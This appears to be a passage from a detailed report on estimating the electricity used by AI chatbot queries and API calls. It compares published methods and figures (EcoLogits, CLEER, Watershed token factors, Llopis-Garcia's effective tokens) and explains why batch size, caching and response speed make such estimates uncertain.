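Most of the measurements also cover only GPUs, so they need to be scaled up to a whole data centre before they are compared with the simulated figures. If GPUs account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, the ML.ENERGY team's figure of 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B becomes 0.30 to 0.42 Wh, a range that includes the simulated 0.39 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, the same adjustment raises 0.11 Wh to between 0.16 and 0.22 Wh, at least two and a half times the simulated median.

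Newer technology, however, can reduce energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate the effect of three improvements separately: better hardware and data centres would cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16 Wh, better serving software would cut it to 0.11 Wh, and better models to 0.08 Wh. Combined, they could cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, but an outsider can't tell which of them a provider already uses. Newer chips alone can quickly make an estimate outdated. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's GB200 systems reached up to 55 times the performance of H100s when each user receives 75 tokens a second. The energy saving is smaller than 55-fold because the newer chips draw more power.

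### EcoLogits

Developers who want an estimate for their own requests can use EcoLogits, an open-source library and web calculator from the non-profit GenAI Impact. It takes the number of output tokens, looks up an assumed size for the model, and applies formulas fitted to measurements of open models. GenAI Impact publishes its assumptions about closed models in a spreadsheet. These assumptions draw on leaks and estimates of development costs, according to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*.

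EcoLogits's older estimates were high. The calculator gave 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for one short prompt, and far higher figures for other models. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* got about 55 Wh for a tweet written with GPT-4. The article examined a LinkedIn post that had used EcoLogits to claim that ten GPT-4 conversations a day for a year emit as much as a flight from New York to Paris. Anne-Laure Ligozat, an expert consulted for the article, thought the tool probably gave the correct order of magnitude, though with high uncertainty.

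Users objected to EcoLogits' estimates. On GitHub, cleophass reported an estimate of up to 35.1 Wh for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o. The maintainers replied that their method might overestimate energy use, mostly because their energy benchmark differed greatly from a large commercial deployment. Another user, samber, suggested that the estimates might be about 100 times too high.

In that second discussion, a maintainer argued that Epoch AI's estimate was the unrealistic one, because it implied about 500 tokens a second when OpenAI's API delivered 50 to 60. But Epoch AI's figure is one chip's output for all its users, while 50 to 60 is the speed one user sees. Oviedo and colleagues' throughput data include 458 tokens a second per H100 for Llama 3.1 405B and 650 for Nemotron Ultra, so Epoch AI's number is plausible.

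EcoLogits later moved to data from the ML.ENERGY Benchmark by Chung and colleagues. AI Impact Tracker's *Methodology*, which documents a browser extension that uses EcoLogits' approach, gives a set of equations with a batch size of 64. It assumes that ChatGPT's model has 900 billion parameters at two bytes each, with 300 billion active. For a 300-token answer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. With a 20% allowance, the model needs 2,160 gigabytes of memory, or 27 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding up to a power of two gives 32.
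2. Each chip uses 0.00021 Wh per output token, so 32 chips use about 2.0 Wh.
3. The rest of the server adds 0.1 Wh, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to about 2.6 Wh.

Batching therefore lowers the estimate considerably, but it is still about eight times the median from Oviedo and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the assumed model size. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the number of chips and the energy.

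The assumptions also conflict. AI Impact Tracker assumes that ChatGPT generates 65 tokens a second per user. At that speed, with 64 users in a batch, the energy formula implies that each chip draws about 3,200 watts, more than four times an H100's rated power. The real service must use a smaller model, a different batch size or more efficient hardware than the equations are based on.

An error in the published formula shows how easily a wrong calculation can produce a plausible result. As printed, the formula gives the number of chips as log₂ 32, or 5, instead of 32. Five of these chips couldn't hold the model, but using that number would lower the estimate from 2.6 to 0.4 Wh, close to the figures that other analysts and companies have published.

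### Do the figures near 0.3 Wh confirm one another?

Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh and Oviedo and colleagues' 0.31 Wh lie between the company figures of 0.24 Wh from Google and 0.34 Wh from Altman. The four numbers partly rely on the same inputs, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues both assume servers with H100 chips and a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts. Both assume an average power draw of 70% of that maximum, citing the same study, which two of Oviedo's co-authors helped write. They also cite the same collection of chatbot conversations for response lengths. Oviedo and colleagues cite an Epoch AI article on model sizes to justify representing commercial models with ones above 200 billion parameters. An error in any of these would move both estimates in the same direction.

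The two estimates differ in how they arrive at throughput, the most important input. Epoch AI works from operations and an assumed utilisation, while Oviedo and colleagues use published test results. The estimates also agree less closely than their headline figures do, because they assume different answer lengths. Epoch AI assumed 500 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assumed a median of 300. At 300 tokens, Epoch AI's method gives 0.18 Wh, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.75 for answers of the same length.

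The choice of models also affects the estimate. Oviedo and colleagues' median for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.63 Wh, ten times their median for Mixtral 8x22B. They got 0.31 Wh by pooling three models, and the figures from Epoch AI, Altman and Google were already public when they did so. A different but defensible selection could have given a result well away from 0.3 Wh.

Google's figure is the most independent of the four, because Google metered its own machines, which use its own chips. But it covers a mix of large and small models with unknown answer lengths, and it includes the energy used by idle machines, which the 0.31 Wh figure leaves out. Altman gave no method for his figure, so it adds little.

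Together, the metered figure and the throughput tests are strong evidence that a short answer from a large chatbot in 2025 used tenths of a watt-hour rather than several watt-hours. They aren't precise enough to give a second significant digit. Neither bottom-up estimate was based on the models or chips that leading services run in late 2026.

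## Response speed as a proxy

Calculating from throughput requires knowing how many tokens a whole server writes per second, which providers of closed models don't publish. Users can see only how fast their own answers arrive. Several researchers have tried to estimate energy from that speed, and their argument has four premises:

1. An outsider can time a response from an API.
2. Time multiplied by power gives energy.
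3. The likely hardware indicates how much power the server draws.
4. The likely batch size indicates the user's share of that power.

### How a two-second answer became 0.42 Wh

A widely cited estimate of this kind is 0.42 Wh for a short query to GPT-4o. It comes from Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, a study of 30 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. They took their speed data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services through their APIs. For each model they used the wait for the first token and the number of tokens per second after that, each as a range from slow to fast runs. They then applied this formula:

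*energy = (wait for first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × user's share of server power × PUE*

For GPT-4o, "How Hungry is AI?" assumes a server with eight H100 or H200 chips and a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts. It assumes the GPUs run at 45 to 60% of their maximum power and the rest of the server at 50%, for a total draw of about 5.2 kilowatts. Eight requests share the server, so each accounts for 650 watts, or about 730 watts at a PUE of 1.12. At that power, an answer that uses 0.42 Wh takes about 2.1 seconds.

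The study gives these averages for a 300-token answer to a short prompt and a 1,500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt:

| Model | Short query | Long query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 Wh | 0.45 Wh |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 Wh | 1.65 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.79 Wh |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 Wh | 5.52 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 Wh | 11.63 Wh |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.51 Wh | 13.84 Wh |
| o3 | 7.03 Wh | 39.22 Wh |
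| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.82 Wh | 33.63 Wh |

The two Llama models are a useful check because they are the same size, and the study assigned them the same host and chips. The fourfold gap between their energy estimates for short queries and the sevenfold gap for long ones therefore come entirely from the recorded speeds. Llama 3.1 70B may have been running on a slower or less well-tuned service. The study's estimate of 1.10 Wh for this model is also about 12 times the median that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for it from server throughput.

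DeepSeek-R1's energy estimate for a short query implies a response time of more than 100 seconds. The model probably spent most of that time reasoning before its first visible token, which does use energy, but time in a queue would look the same. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't reason at length, yet its estimate for a short query is still eight times GPT-4o's. The study assumed a higher PUE for DeepSeek's data centres, but that accounts for only 13% more energy, and the rest of the difference comes from slower responses.

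### Guessing the chips

Jegham and colleagues sorted the models into five size classes and assigned each class between one and eight GPUs. They put flagship models of undisclosed size, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the largest class. They classified some smaller closed models partly by speed, so for those models speed affects both the response time and the assumed hardware.

Jegham and colleagues' treatment of GPT-4o mini shows the risk of using response speed to estimate energy use. The model generated tokens 60% more slowly than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API, and 27% more slowly on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A smaller model should be at least as fast on the same chips, so they concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100s. They supported this with a statistical test, which found that their energy estimates for the two services differed significantly for longer answers. But they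 had calculated those estimates from the speeds and the assumed chips, so the test could only confirm that the speeds differed.

The study assumes GPT-4o mini ran on older chips, which gives it the same 0.42 Wh as the larger GPT-4o. OpenAI may instead have been running GPT-4o mini in larger batches, which would also slow down each user's answer but would lower the energy per answer.

Even an outsider who knows the exact machine could be wrong about its power draw by almost a factor of two, because the draw also depends on the model. Yang and Armour ran several models on a server with eight H100s, one request at a time. The server drew 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts for mixture-of-experts models and 3.2 kilowatts for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model.

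### Eight requests at a time

Batch size matters more than the choice of chip. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight requests per batch because most services return the first token in under a second, which earlier studies had found to be consistent with batches of 4 to 16. But the wait for the first token mostly reflects the queue and prefill, so it is weak evidence of how many requests share the chips during decode.

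The study's appendix recalculates GPT-4o's energy use for other batch sizes. Doubling the batch from four requests to eight lowers it by about 45%, and doubling again to 16 lowers it by another 43%. The 0.42 Wh estimate, which assumes a batch of eight, would therefore be about 0.76 Wh with a batch of four and 0.24 Wh with a batch of 16. The published margin of plus or minus 0.13 Wh doesn't cover this range because it reflects only variation in speed.

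Commercial batches may be much larger. Chung and colleagues, for example, fitted 512 conversations on a single B200 chip. If the GPT-4o server handled 64 users at once, still answered each in 2.1 seconds, and drew 70% of its maximum power, the estimate would fall to about 0.07 Wh.

The assumed batch of eight users also looks too small when checked against throughput. Eight users who each receive 300 tokens in 2.1 seconds get about 1,150 tokens a second in total. In the published tests that Oviedo and colleagues collected, eight H100s generated 2,050 to 3,662 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B, which probably has several times as many active parameters as GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's heavy traffic lets it use larger batches than smaller providers can. Their assumed power of 5.2 kilowatts is low for a busy server, which offsets part of the error from the small batch.

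Their 0.42 Wh is close to the 0.34 Wh that Altman later gave for an average ChatGPT query, but this is weak support because errors in batch size and answer length could easily cancel out. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) compares its energy model with Altman's figure and with those from Google and Microsoft's researchers, but doesn't calibrate to them because the workloads, statistical definitions and operating conditions behind them aren't known well enough.

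### What the clock records

The response time an outsider measures also includes time when the chips aren't working on that user's request. Network delay is the smaller problem. At 730 watts, an extra tenth of a second of network delay adds 0.02 Wh to the GPT-4o estimate, or about 5%.

Queueing can distort the estimate much more. A request that waits two seconds for a free place in a batch uses almost no energy while it waits, but the wait nearly doubles the estimate. Queues also form when servers are busy and batches are usually fuller, so the estimate can rise when the energy per request falls.

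Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, also makes speed an unreliable proxy for energy. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) notes that such techniques improve speed but can have mixed effects on energy. The large model rejects some of the drafted tokens, and the computation that went into them is wasted. Checking drafts uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle when the server is quiet, but it competes with other users' requests when the server is full.

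Suppose drafting doubles the speed of each answer and raises the server's power by a fifth. If the batch size stays the same, the energy per answer falls by 40%. An estimate that assumes constant power shows a 50% fall, which is a tolerable error. But if the provider also has to halve the batch to make room for the extra work, the energy per answer rises by 20%, while the estimate still shows a 50% fall.

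Some providers charge extra for a faster mode of the same model. One way to offer this is to run smaller batches:

| | Standard mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the batch | 32 | 8 |
| Speed each user sees | 50 tokens a second | 100 tokens a second |
| Total for the server | 1,600 tokens a second | 800 tokens a second |

In this invented example, a fast answer uses twice the energy of a standard one if the server draws the same power in both modes, or somewhat less than twice if the smaller batch lowers its power. An estimate that assumes a fixed batch size would report half the energy. A provider could also create a fast mode by moving the model to newer chips, which might lower the energy of each answer. A customer who times the two modes can't tell which method the provider uses.

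### The same model at home and through an API

In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) tried to base the method on measurements. Some of them had also worked on *The Real Cost of Context*. They used two small models, Mistral-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, which anyone can download and Mistral also offers through its API. They ran the same 100 prompts ten times on each of six kinds of Nvidia GPU, in batches of eight, and recorded energy use with the software tool CarbonTracker. They also ran the prompts ten times each through Mistral's free and paid APIs, at different times of day.

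The API finished Mistral-7B's prompts in less than half the time of the fastest local GPU, but mostly because it wrote about a third as many tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a fairer comparison. Energy here is in milliwatt-hours (mWh), or thousandths of a watt-hour:

| | Mistral-7B, time per token | Mistral-7B, energy per token | NeMo, time per token | NeMo, energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
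| A100, 40 GB | 8.5 ms | 1.06 mWh | 11.7 ms | 1.47 mWh |
| H100 | 5.1 ms | 1.07 mWh | 6.4 ms | 1.37 mWh |
| H100 PCIe (lower power) | 5.6 ms | 0.90 mWh | 7.1 ms | 1.17 mWh |
| H200 | 4.8 ms | 1.04 mWh | 6.1 ms | 1.33 mWh |
| Paid API | 6.6 ms | unknown | 6.6 ms | unknown |

For NeMo, the API's time per token falls within the range of the H100 and H200 chips. For Mistral-7B, it falls between that range and the A100's times. Krupp and colleagues conclude that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy and that the H100 PCIe is a good stand-in for Mistral's servers. They caution that two setups with the same time per token may not use the same energy per token, since a provider can split a model across several chips to make it faster.

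The paper's own local measurements give little support for using response speed as a proxy for energy across different chips. With Mistral-7B, the H100 took 41% less time per token than the A100 but used practically the same energy because it drew more power. The paper doesn't report a correlation between time and energy, but calculating one from its averages for the six GPUs gives about 0.06 for Mistral-7B and 0.5 for NeMo, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Six points are too few for a precise value. The correlation would probably be much higher on a single machine with a fixed batch size, but an outsider doesn't know the machine or the batch size.

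The energy figures for the API also depend less on timing than the paper's title suggests. Krupp and colleagues used response time only to choose the GPU. They then multiplied the number of tokens from the API by the energy per token on their own H100 PCIe, which gave 100 Wh for the 100 prompts to the paid version of Mistral-7B. The paper labels this figure "measured", although nobody metered the API's servers. Multiplying the GPU's average power by the API's response time, as the paper's formula prescribes, gives about 118 Wh.

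A larger problem is that the local time per token is calculated across eight requests running together. If the researchers sent prompts to the API one at a time, 6.6 milliseconds is the time per token for a single user of a shared server. The closest local figures would then describe the combined output of a whole batch, and their similarity to the API figure would be a coincidence.

The local setup was also far less efficient than a busy service. It used 0.90 mWh (3.3 joules) per token, more than 20 times the 0.151 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for a model over four times as large on a full B200. Newer chips explain part of the difference, and the measurement boundary may explain more. CarbonTracker's energy readings imply that the H100 PCIe drew an average of 585 watts, although the paper lists its rated power as 400 watts. Krupp and colleagues attribute the excess to losses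 on the card, but it could also come from other equipment or a cooling allowance included in the readings.

If a particular GPU's response time matches an API's, that GPU could have produced the API's speed. The match doesn't rule out other chips or show how many users shared the hardware. Krupp and colleagues recommend further tests with different batch sizes, chips and ways of splitting a model.

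### Faster settings that use more energy

Speed is an imperfect proxy for energy use even when the hardware is known. *EnergyLens* (Palladino, Palermo and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, varying the batch size, the length of the text and how each model was split across chips. In over 20% of the configurations tested, the fastest setting wasn't the one that used the least energy.

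Much of the divergence between response time and energy use comes from how a model is split across chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the computation within each layer and then exchange their results. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles different layers, so some chips wait for others while still drawing power. If two chips finish an answer in 60% of the time one would take, and each draws as much power as the single chip, the answer arrives sooner but uses 20% more energy.

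Palladino and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts energy directly. It adds the energy of prefill, the energy of decode and a fixed overhead that grows with the number of chips:

*energy = prefill energy + decode energy + overhead of splitting the model*

The prefill and decode terms rise with the number of tokens and fall with batch size, but each doubling of the batch reduces them by less than the one before. Each term also has separate exponents for the two ways of splitting the model. After its 12 constants were fitted to about 50 measurements, the equation picked the lowest-energy configuration 88% of the time. The best earlier formula, which predicts response time and treats the fastest setting as the most efficient, did so 61% of the time.

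Speed is still useful to someone tuning their own server, because the fastest setting was often also the most energy-efficient. But Palladino and colleagues tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters on a handful of chips, while large commercial models can run on many more. An outsider also can't take the 50 measurements that the equation needs.

### CLEER

A newer method called CLEER replaces the single assumed batch size with a large set of measurements. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, launched it in September 2026. Its chief executive is Boris Gamazaychikov, who also co-leads AI Energy Score. CLEER stands for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, and the method has four steps:

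1. Testing. The group measured more than 20 open models with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. It varied the chips, the batch size, the serving software and the way it split each model, for a total of more than 2,400 test runs and 425 million tokens.
2. Mapping. It matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar.
3. Projection. It places the closed model on power curves measured with those open models and reads off an energy per token.
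4. Distribution. The group's name for this step, and the word "range" in the method's name, suggest that it expresses the estimate as a spread of values.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* then applies the energy per token to typical sessions, which the group based on public records of chatbot conversations and coding agents. The totals cover accelerators, host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. The dashboard also shows emissions, calculated by default as if the electricity came from on-site gas generators.

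The group reports these ratios:

| Comparison | Difference in estimated energy |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest model on the same task | More than 30 times |
| Typical agent session and typical chat session, same model | 27 times |
| Heavy agent session and typical chat session, same model | More than 100 times |
| High-capability models and lightweight ones, on average | Nearly 4 times |

The high-capability group includes Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, and the lightweight group includes Haiku and Terra. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use.

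The ratio of 27 isn't comparable to Hausfather's multiple of 600, because CLEER compares whole sessions and Hausfather compared single prompts. The dashboard also gives every model the same number of tokens, so the differences between models reflect energy per token but not how much each model writes. A model that reasons at length could use far more energy in practice than its place on the dashboard suggests.

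CLEER improves on a fixed batch of eight because its curves come from real servers under a range of loads. Its weak point is the match between closed and open models, since a large model in small batches can deliver tokens at the same speed as a smaller model in large batches while using much more energy per token. Testing more open models narrows down the plausible explanations for a given speed, but it can't show which one applies to a closed service.

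Unusual hardware makes matching harder. Outsiders can't meter Google's TPUs, so the group uses a separate method for Gemini. This method starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed, the published power of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It then repeats a simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs. If Claude or ChatGPT also runs partly on chips other than GPUs, the ordinary CLEER method could be wrong for those models too.

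The group's launch announcement lists the headline ratios without margins of error. The ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, because an error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same proportion cancels out when one estimate is divided by another. For instance, the dashboard's default PUE of 1.45 is above the range that Oviedo and colleagues assume for large operators, which raises every estimate but leaves the ratios unchanged. A mistake about one model's batch size doesn't cancel out.

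The group also calibrates CLEER against the few figures providers have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is not independent evidence that the method works. The group says that trustworthy measurements from a provider could replace the estimates for that provider's models. Companies are using the estimates in the meantime. Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices* lists the online marketplace Etsy as the first corporate user. In Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), Gamazaychikov told Emily Pontecorvo that he hopes any provider that considers the numbers badly wrong will "come out and prove it with some actual data".

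## API calls, tokens and spending as proxies

The Sustainable AI Group needed more than 2,400 test runs to build CLEER, but a company that buys AI services usually has only a count of API calls, a record of tokens, or an invoice to work with.

### Counting calls

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of calls by a fixed amount of energy:

*energy = API calls × energy per call*

At 0.3 Wh per call, 10,000 calls use 3 kWh. This estimate is reliable only if the count includes every call, the calls are similar, and the energy figure applies to the model used.

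Request counts taken from a browser miss most of the computation. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot a question, the browser logs one request to the shop's server, however many times the server then calls the model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of model calls at 5 to 50 or more when an agent handles the request. The shop's server log is more complete, but it still leaves out any safety checks and routing that the provider runs behind its API.

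Rejected calls and retries can make the number of logged calls overstate or understate the computing done. If the provider rejects a call for exceeding a usage limit, the chips do almost no work, but the log may still record the call. If a program stops waiting and sends the same request again, the server may finish both answers, while a log of successful responses shows only one.

Batch jobs affect both the number of calls counted and the energy per request. Several providers let customers upload a file of thousands of requests and collect the answers hours later at a discount. The whole file would appear as a single call in a log of uploads. The provider can run these requests in very full batches, which lowers the energy per token. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) reports that an H100 used 3.37 joules per output token with few simultaneous requests and 0.104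 joules at full load. At those rates, the GPU energy for a 300-token answer is 0.28 Wh with few simultaneous requests and 0.009 Wh at full load.

The energy a call uses depends on its length as much as on load. A call that labels one sentence may carry 50 tokens, while a call from a coding agent may carry 50,000, but a fixed figure per call gives both the same energy. That figure often comes from a disclosure such as Google's 0.24 Wh, which is per prompt, not per call. If each prompt takes eight calls, multiplying the number of calls by 0.24 Wh counts the same energy up to eight times.

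### Energy factors for tokens

Developers who have token counts can use an estimate that grows with the length of the call. Bistline and most of the other contributors to the framework work at the carbon-accounting company Watershed. For models on large cloud platforms, they propose 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens, 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens and a PUE of 1.10:

*energy in Wh = (input tokens × 0.32 + output tokens × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10*

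A chat call with 500 input and 300 output tokens gives:

*(500 × 0.32 + 300 × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10 ≈ 0.49 Wh*

A coding call with 50,000 input and 1,000 output tokens gives:

*(50,000 × 0.32 + 1,000 × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10 ≈ 18.7 Wh*

The coding call uses 38 times as much energy as the chat call, although each counts as one call. If a tenth of a company's 10,000 daily calls are like the coding call and the rest are like the chat call, these factors give a total of 23 kWh a day. Applying the chat call's 0.49 Wh to every call gives 4.9 kWh.

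Bistline and colleagues derived the factors from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, not from a measurement of energy per token. They assumed that a prompt involves about 500 tokens and that an output token uses three times as much energy as an input token, a ratio taken from an earlier study. The numbers fit if 375 of the tokens are input and 125 are output, with each group using 0.12 Wh in total.

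Google never published its token counts, so the 500 is a guess, and the factors depend heavily on it. Llopis-Garcia, whose alternative method also starts from tokens, uses 928 input and 282 output tokens for a typical chat exchange. If Google's median prompt were that long, the same calculation would give 0.14 and 0.41 Wh per 1,000 tokens, less than half the proposed values. Llopis-Garcia also points out that Google's figure already includes facility overhead, so multiplying it by a PUE of 1.10 counts that overhead twice.

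For an unknown provider, the defaults rise to 0.70 and 2.1 Wh per 1,000 tokens, with a PUE of 1.56. The estimate for the chat call then triples to 1.5 Wh, solely because the customer knows less about the provider.

The Watershed factor for input tokens, equivalent to 1.15 joules per token, looks too high for long inputs. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, measured coding agents and estimated 0.034 joules of GPU energy per fresh input token for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B200. Commercial models may be several times larger, and the Watershed factor covers more equipment than the GPU, but these differences would have to explain a 34-fold gap.

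Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that fixed factors tend to understate the energy of long calls, because they ignore the extra work per token in long contexts. Fixed factors can also overstate it, because they apply the full rate to text that the server has already processed.

### The cost of a cached token

Suppose the server already has 90% of the coding call's 50,000 input tokens in its cache. The Watershed defaults have no separate rate for these, although Bistline and colleagues suggest using one where the provider reports cached tokens. Llopis-Garcia's method gives a cached token a sixth of the energy of an uncached one. With that ratio, the Watershed factors give:

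*(5,000 × 0.32 + 45,000 × 0.32 ÷ 6 + 1,000 × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10 ≈ 5.5 Wh*

The sixth is a judgement. Llopis-Garcia sets a cached token at 0.05 of an output token and an uncached one at 0.30. The 0.05 lies between 0.02, which API prices suggest, and 0.10, which comes from an experiment that ran prefill and decode on separate chips. Llopis-Garcia writes that no published energy measurement of a cache read exists, but Cho and colleagues had estimated one earlier in 2026. They recorded the GPU energy of each model call their agents made, then used a regression to find how much each kind of token added:

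| Model and chip | Uncached input token | Cached input token | Output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters (3 billion active), A100 | 0.0305 J | 0.00136 J | 0.97 J |
| Same model, B200 | 0.0064 J | 0.00054 J | 0.66 J |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters, B200 | 0.0340 J | 0.00204 J | 3.51 J |

A cached token took between 1/22 and 1/12 of the energy of an uncached one. Those ratios would lower the estimate for the coding call to between 3.5 and 4.1 Wh. The formula by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues implied a ratio of about 1/3, which would raise the estimate to 8.1 Wh. The energy used per cached token probably varies with the model and the length of its output.

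Simply adding up all the tokens is a poor proxy. In tests on software tasks with the 35-billion-parameter model, Cho and colleagues compared a single agent with two systems that divide the work among several agents:

| System | Total tokens per task | Output tokens per task | GPU energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.81 million | 16,800 | 2.9 Wh |
| BOAD | 3.93 million | 28,500 | 4.8 Wh |
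| HyperAgent | 2.47 million | 48,500 | 7.1 Wh |

HyperAgent used the most energy of the three systems despite using the fewest tokens overall. Its agents repeatedly looked up the same code and wrote it out again for one another. Energy use closely followed the number of output tokens, at 0.5 to 0.6 joules per output token in all three systems.

### Weighting tokens

Llopis-Garcia converts every kind of token into an equivalent number of output tokens, called effective tokens:

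*effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × uncached input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339*

The division avoids counting input twice. The energy data come from the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, which divides a request's total GPU energy by its number of output tokens, so the result already includes the energy used to read the input. Llopis-Garcia adjusts the data to a standard mix of 1.13 uncached input tokens per output token. At a weight of 0.30, that input counts as 0.339 of an output token.

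Models fall into three size classes, and the energy per effective token is the average for the open models in the class. For the middle class on H100 chips, the average is 0.4285 joules of GPU energy. Llopis-Garcia multiplies this by 1.50 for the rest of the server, 1.10 for idle machines and a PUE of 1.20:

*0.4285 × 1.50 × 1.10 × 1.20 ≈ 0.85 joules, or 0.24 Wh per 1,000 effective tokens*

The small class comes to 0.07 Wh and the frontier class to 0.88 Wh. A closed model of unknown size is classed by its provider's price tier. Names such as "mini" and "haiku" indicate the small class, "sonnet" the middle one and "opus" the largest. Each step up more than triples the energy per token, so putting a model in the wrong class can easily cause a larger error than getting the token weights wrong.

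In Cho and colleagues' tests, an output token took 32 to 103 times as much energy as an uncached input token, whereas Llopis-Garcia's weight of 0.30 implies a ratio of 3.3. Server load explains most of the difference. The 27-billion-parameter model in Cho and colleagues' tests used 3.51 joules per output token, more than 20 times the 0.151 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for a slightly larger model on a fully loaded B200, so each agent call probably ran almost alone on the chip.

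Filling a server would reduce the energy per output token far more than the energy per input token. Dividing Cho and colleagues' 0.034 joules per input token by the 0.151 joules per output token on a full server gives an input token a weight of 0.23 relative to an output token. A weight near 0.30 is therefore plausible for a busy commercial service but far too high for one person running a model alone.

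For carbon accounting, Llopis-Garcia gives 0.039 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per million billed tokens for the middle class of models and 0.147 kilograms for the frontier class. Billed tokens are the ordinary input and output tokens on an invoice. Both figures assume that 85% of the tokens are input, that none are cached, and that the electricity has the world's average carbon intensity. They also include a share of the emissions from making hardware, building data centres and training models.

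Confusing billed tokens with effective tokens leads to large errors. Running a middle-class model produces 0.119 kilograms of emissions per million effective tokens. Multiplying that figure by billed tokens overstates emissions about threefold for the standard mix and about twelvefold for a coding agent.

### Why the two methods disagree

The two methods give these results for the chat and coding calls:

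| Call | Watershed factors | Llopis-Garcia, middle class | Llopis-Garcia, frontier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 500 tokens in and 300 out | 0.49 Wh | 0.08 Wh | 0.29 Wh |
| Coding, 50,000 in and 1,000 out, none cached | 18.7 Wh | 2.8 Wh | 10.5 Wh |
| Same coding call, 90% of input cached | 5.5 Wh, with the borrowed sixth | 0.84 Wh | 3.1 Wh |

For the chat call, the Watershed factors give 6.2 times as much energy as Llopis-Garcia's middle class of models. Counting facility overhead twice accounts for a factor of 1.1. Assuming that Google's median prompt had 500 tokens, instead of the 1,210 in Llopis-Garcia's typical exchange, accounts for about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.4 is the difference between Google's metered service and a benchmarked model from the middle class. The split between these last two factors is uncertain because the length of Google's median prompt is unknown.

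Part of the benchmark's advantage comes from Llopis-Garcia's choice to use, for each open model, the most efficient test setup that still delivers at least 20 tokens a second to each user. Averaging all the setups that meet this minimum would raise the middle-class factor from 0.039 to 0.107 kilograms per million billed tokens. Llopis-Garcia calls the lower value the bottom of the plausible range, and it falls below most published estimates per query.

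The gap between the methods widens when most of the input is cached. For a coding-agent call with 84,600 input tokens, 91% of them cached, and 400 output tokens, Llopis-Garcia got 30.2 Wh with the Watershed defaults and 1.15 Wh with the middle class, a ratio of 26. For a typical chat exchange, the ratio was 6.3.

For a short chat with a large model, both methods give tenths of a watt-hour, in line with Google's metered figure. For coding agents, Llopis-Garcia's method treats cached tokens more realistically, but its energy estimates are probably too low. Neither method has been validated against a metered commercial service, and both come from people with a commercial interest. Llopis-Garcia, for example, founded SOMA AI, which sells reporting software that uses the method.

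Greenpixie, a British start-up, estimates energy per token. According to Llopis-Garcia, its researchers ran open models on H100 and B200 chips and fitted a regression that predicts energy from model size, traffic and how the provider deploys the model. They assume a range of possible sizes for each closed model and repeat the calculation with many sizes drawn from that range, which produces a spread of estimates. Customers supply input and output token counts for each model, and can specify which tokens were cached and which requests ran as batch jobs.

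Trellis reports that Greenpixie launched a free edition of its comparison service in August 2026 and that its customers include Mastercard and Unilever. Greenpixie hasn't published its energy values per token, so outsiders can't check them against the other two methods.

### Buyers without token counts

The available data depend on how a company buys the service. Customers who call a model's API directly can see tokens, cached tokens and the model's name, but learn little about where the model runs. Those who reach the same model through a cloud platform can also see the region. Many chat assistants sold by the seat report only messages or active users. Llopis-Garcia therefore assigns each service to a tier:

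| Tier | What the buyer has | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The provider's own emissions figure for that customer | Use the figure as reported |
| 2a | Token counts for each model | Weight the tokens and apply the class factor |
| 2b | Messages or seats | Estimate the tokens, then continue as in tier 2a |
| 1 | An invoice | Multiply spending by a sector average |

No major provider yet offers the customer-specific, audited figures that tier 3 requires. The default in tier 2b is 30 messages a month for each active seat, a figure that comes mainly from British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The default for heavy users is 325.

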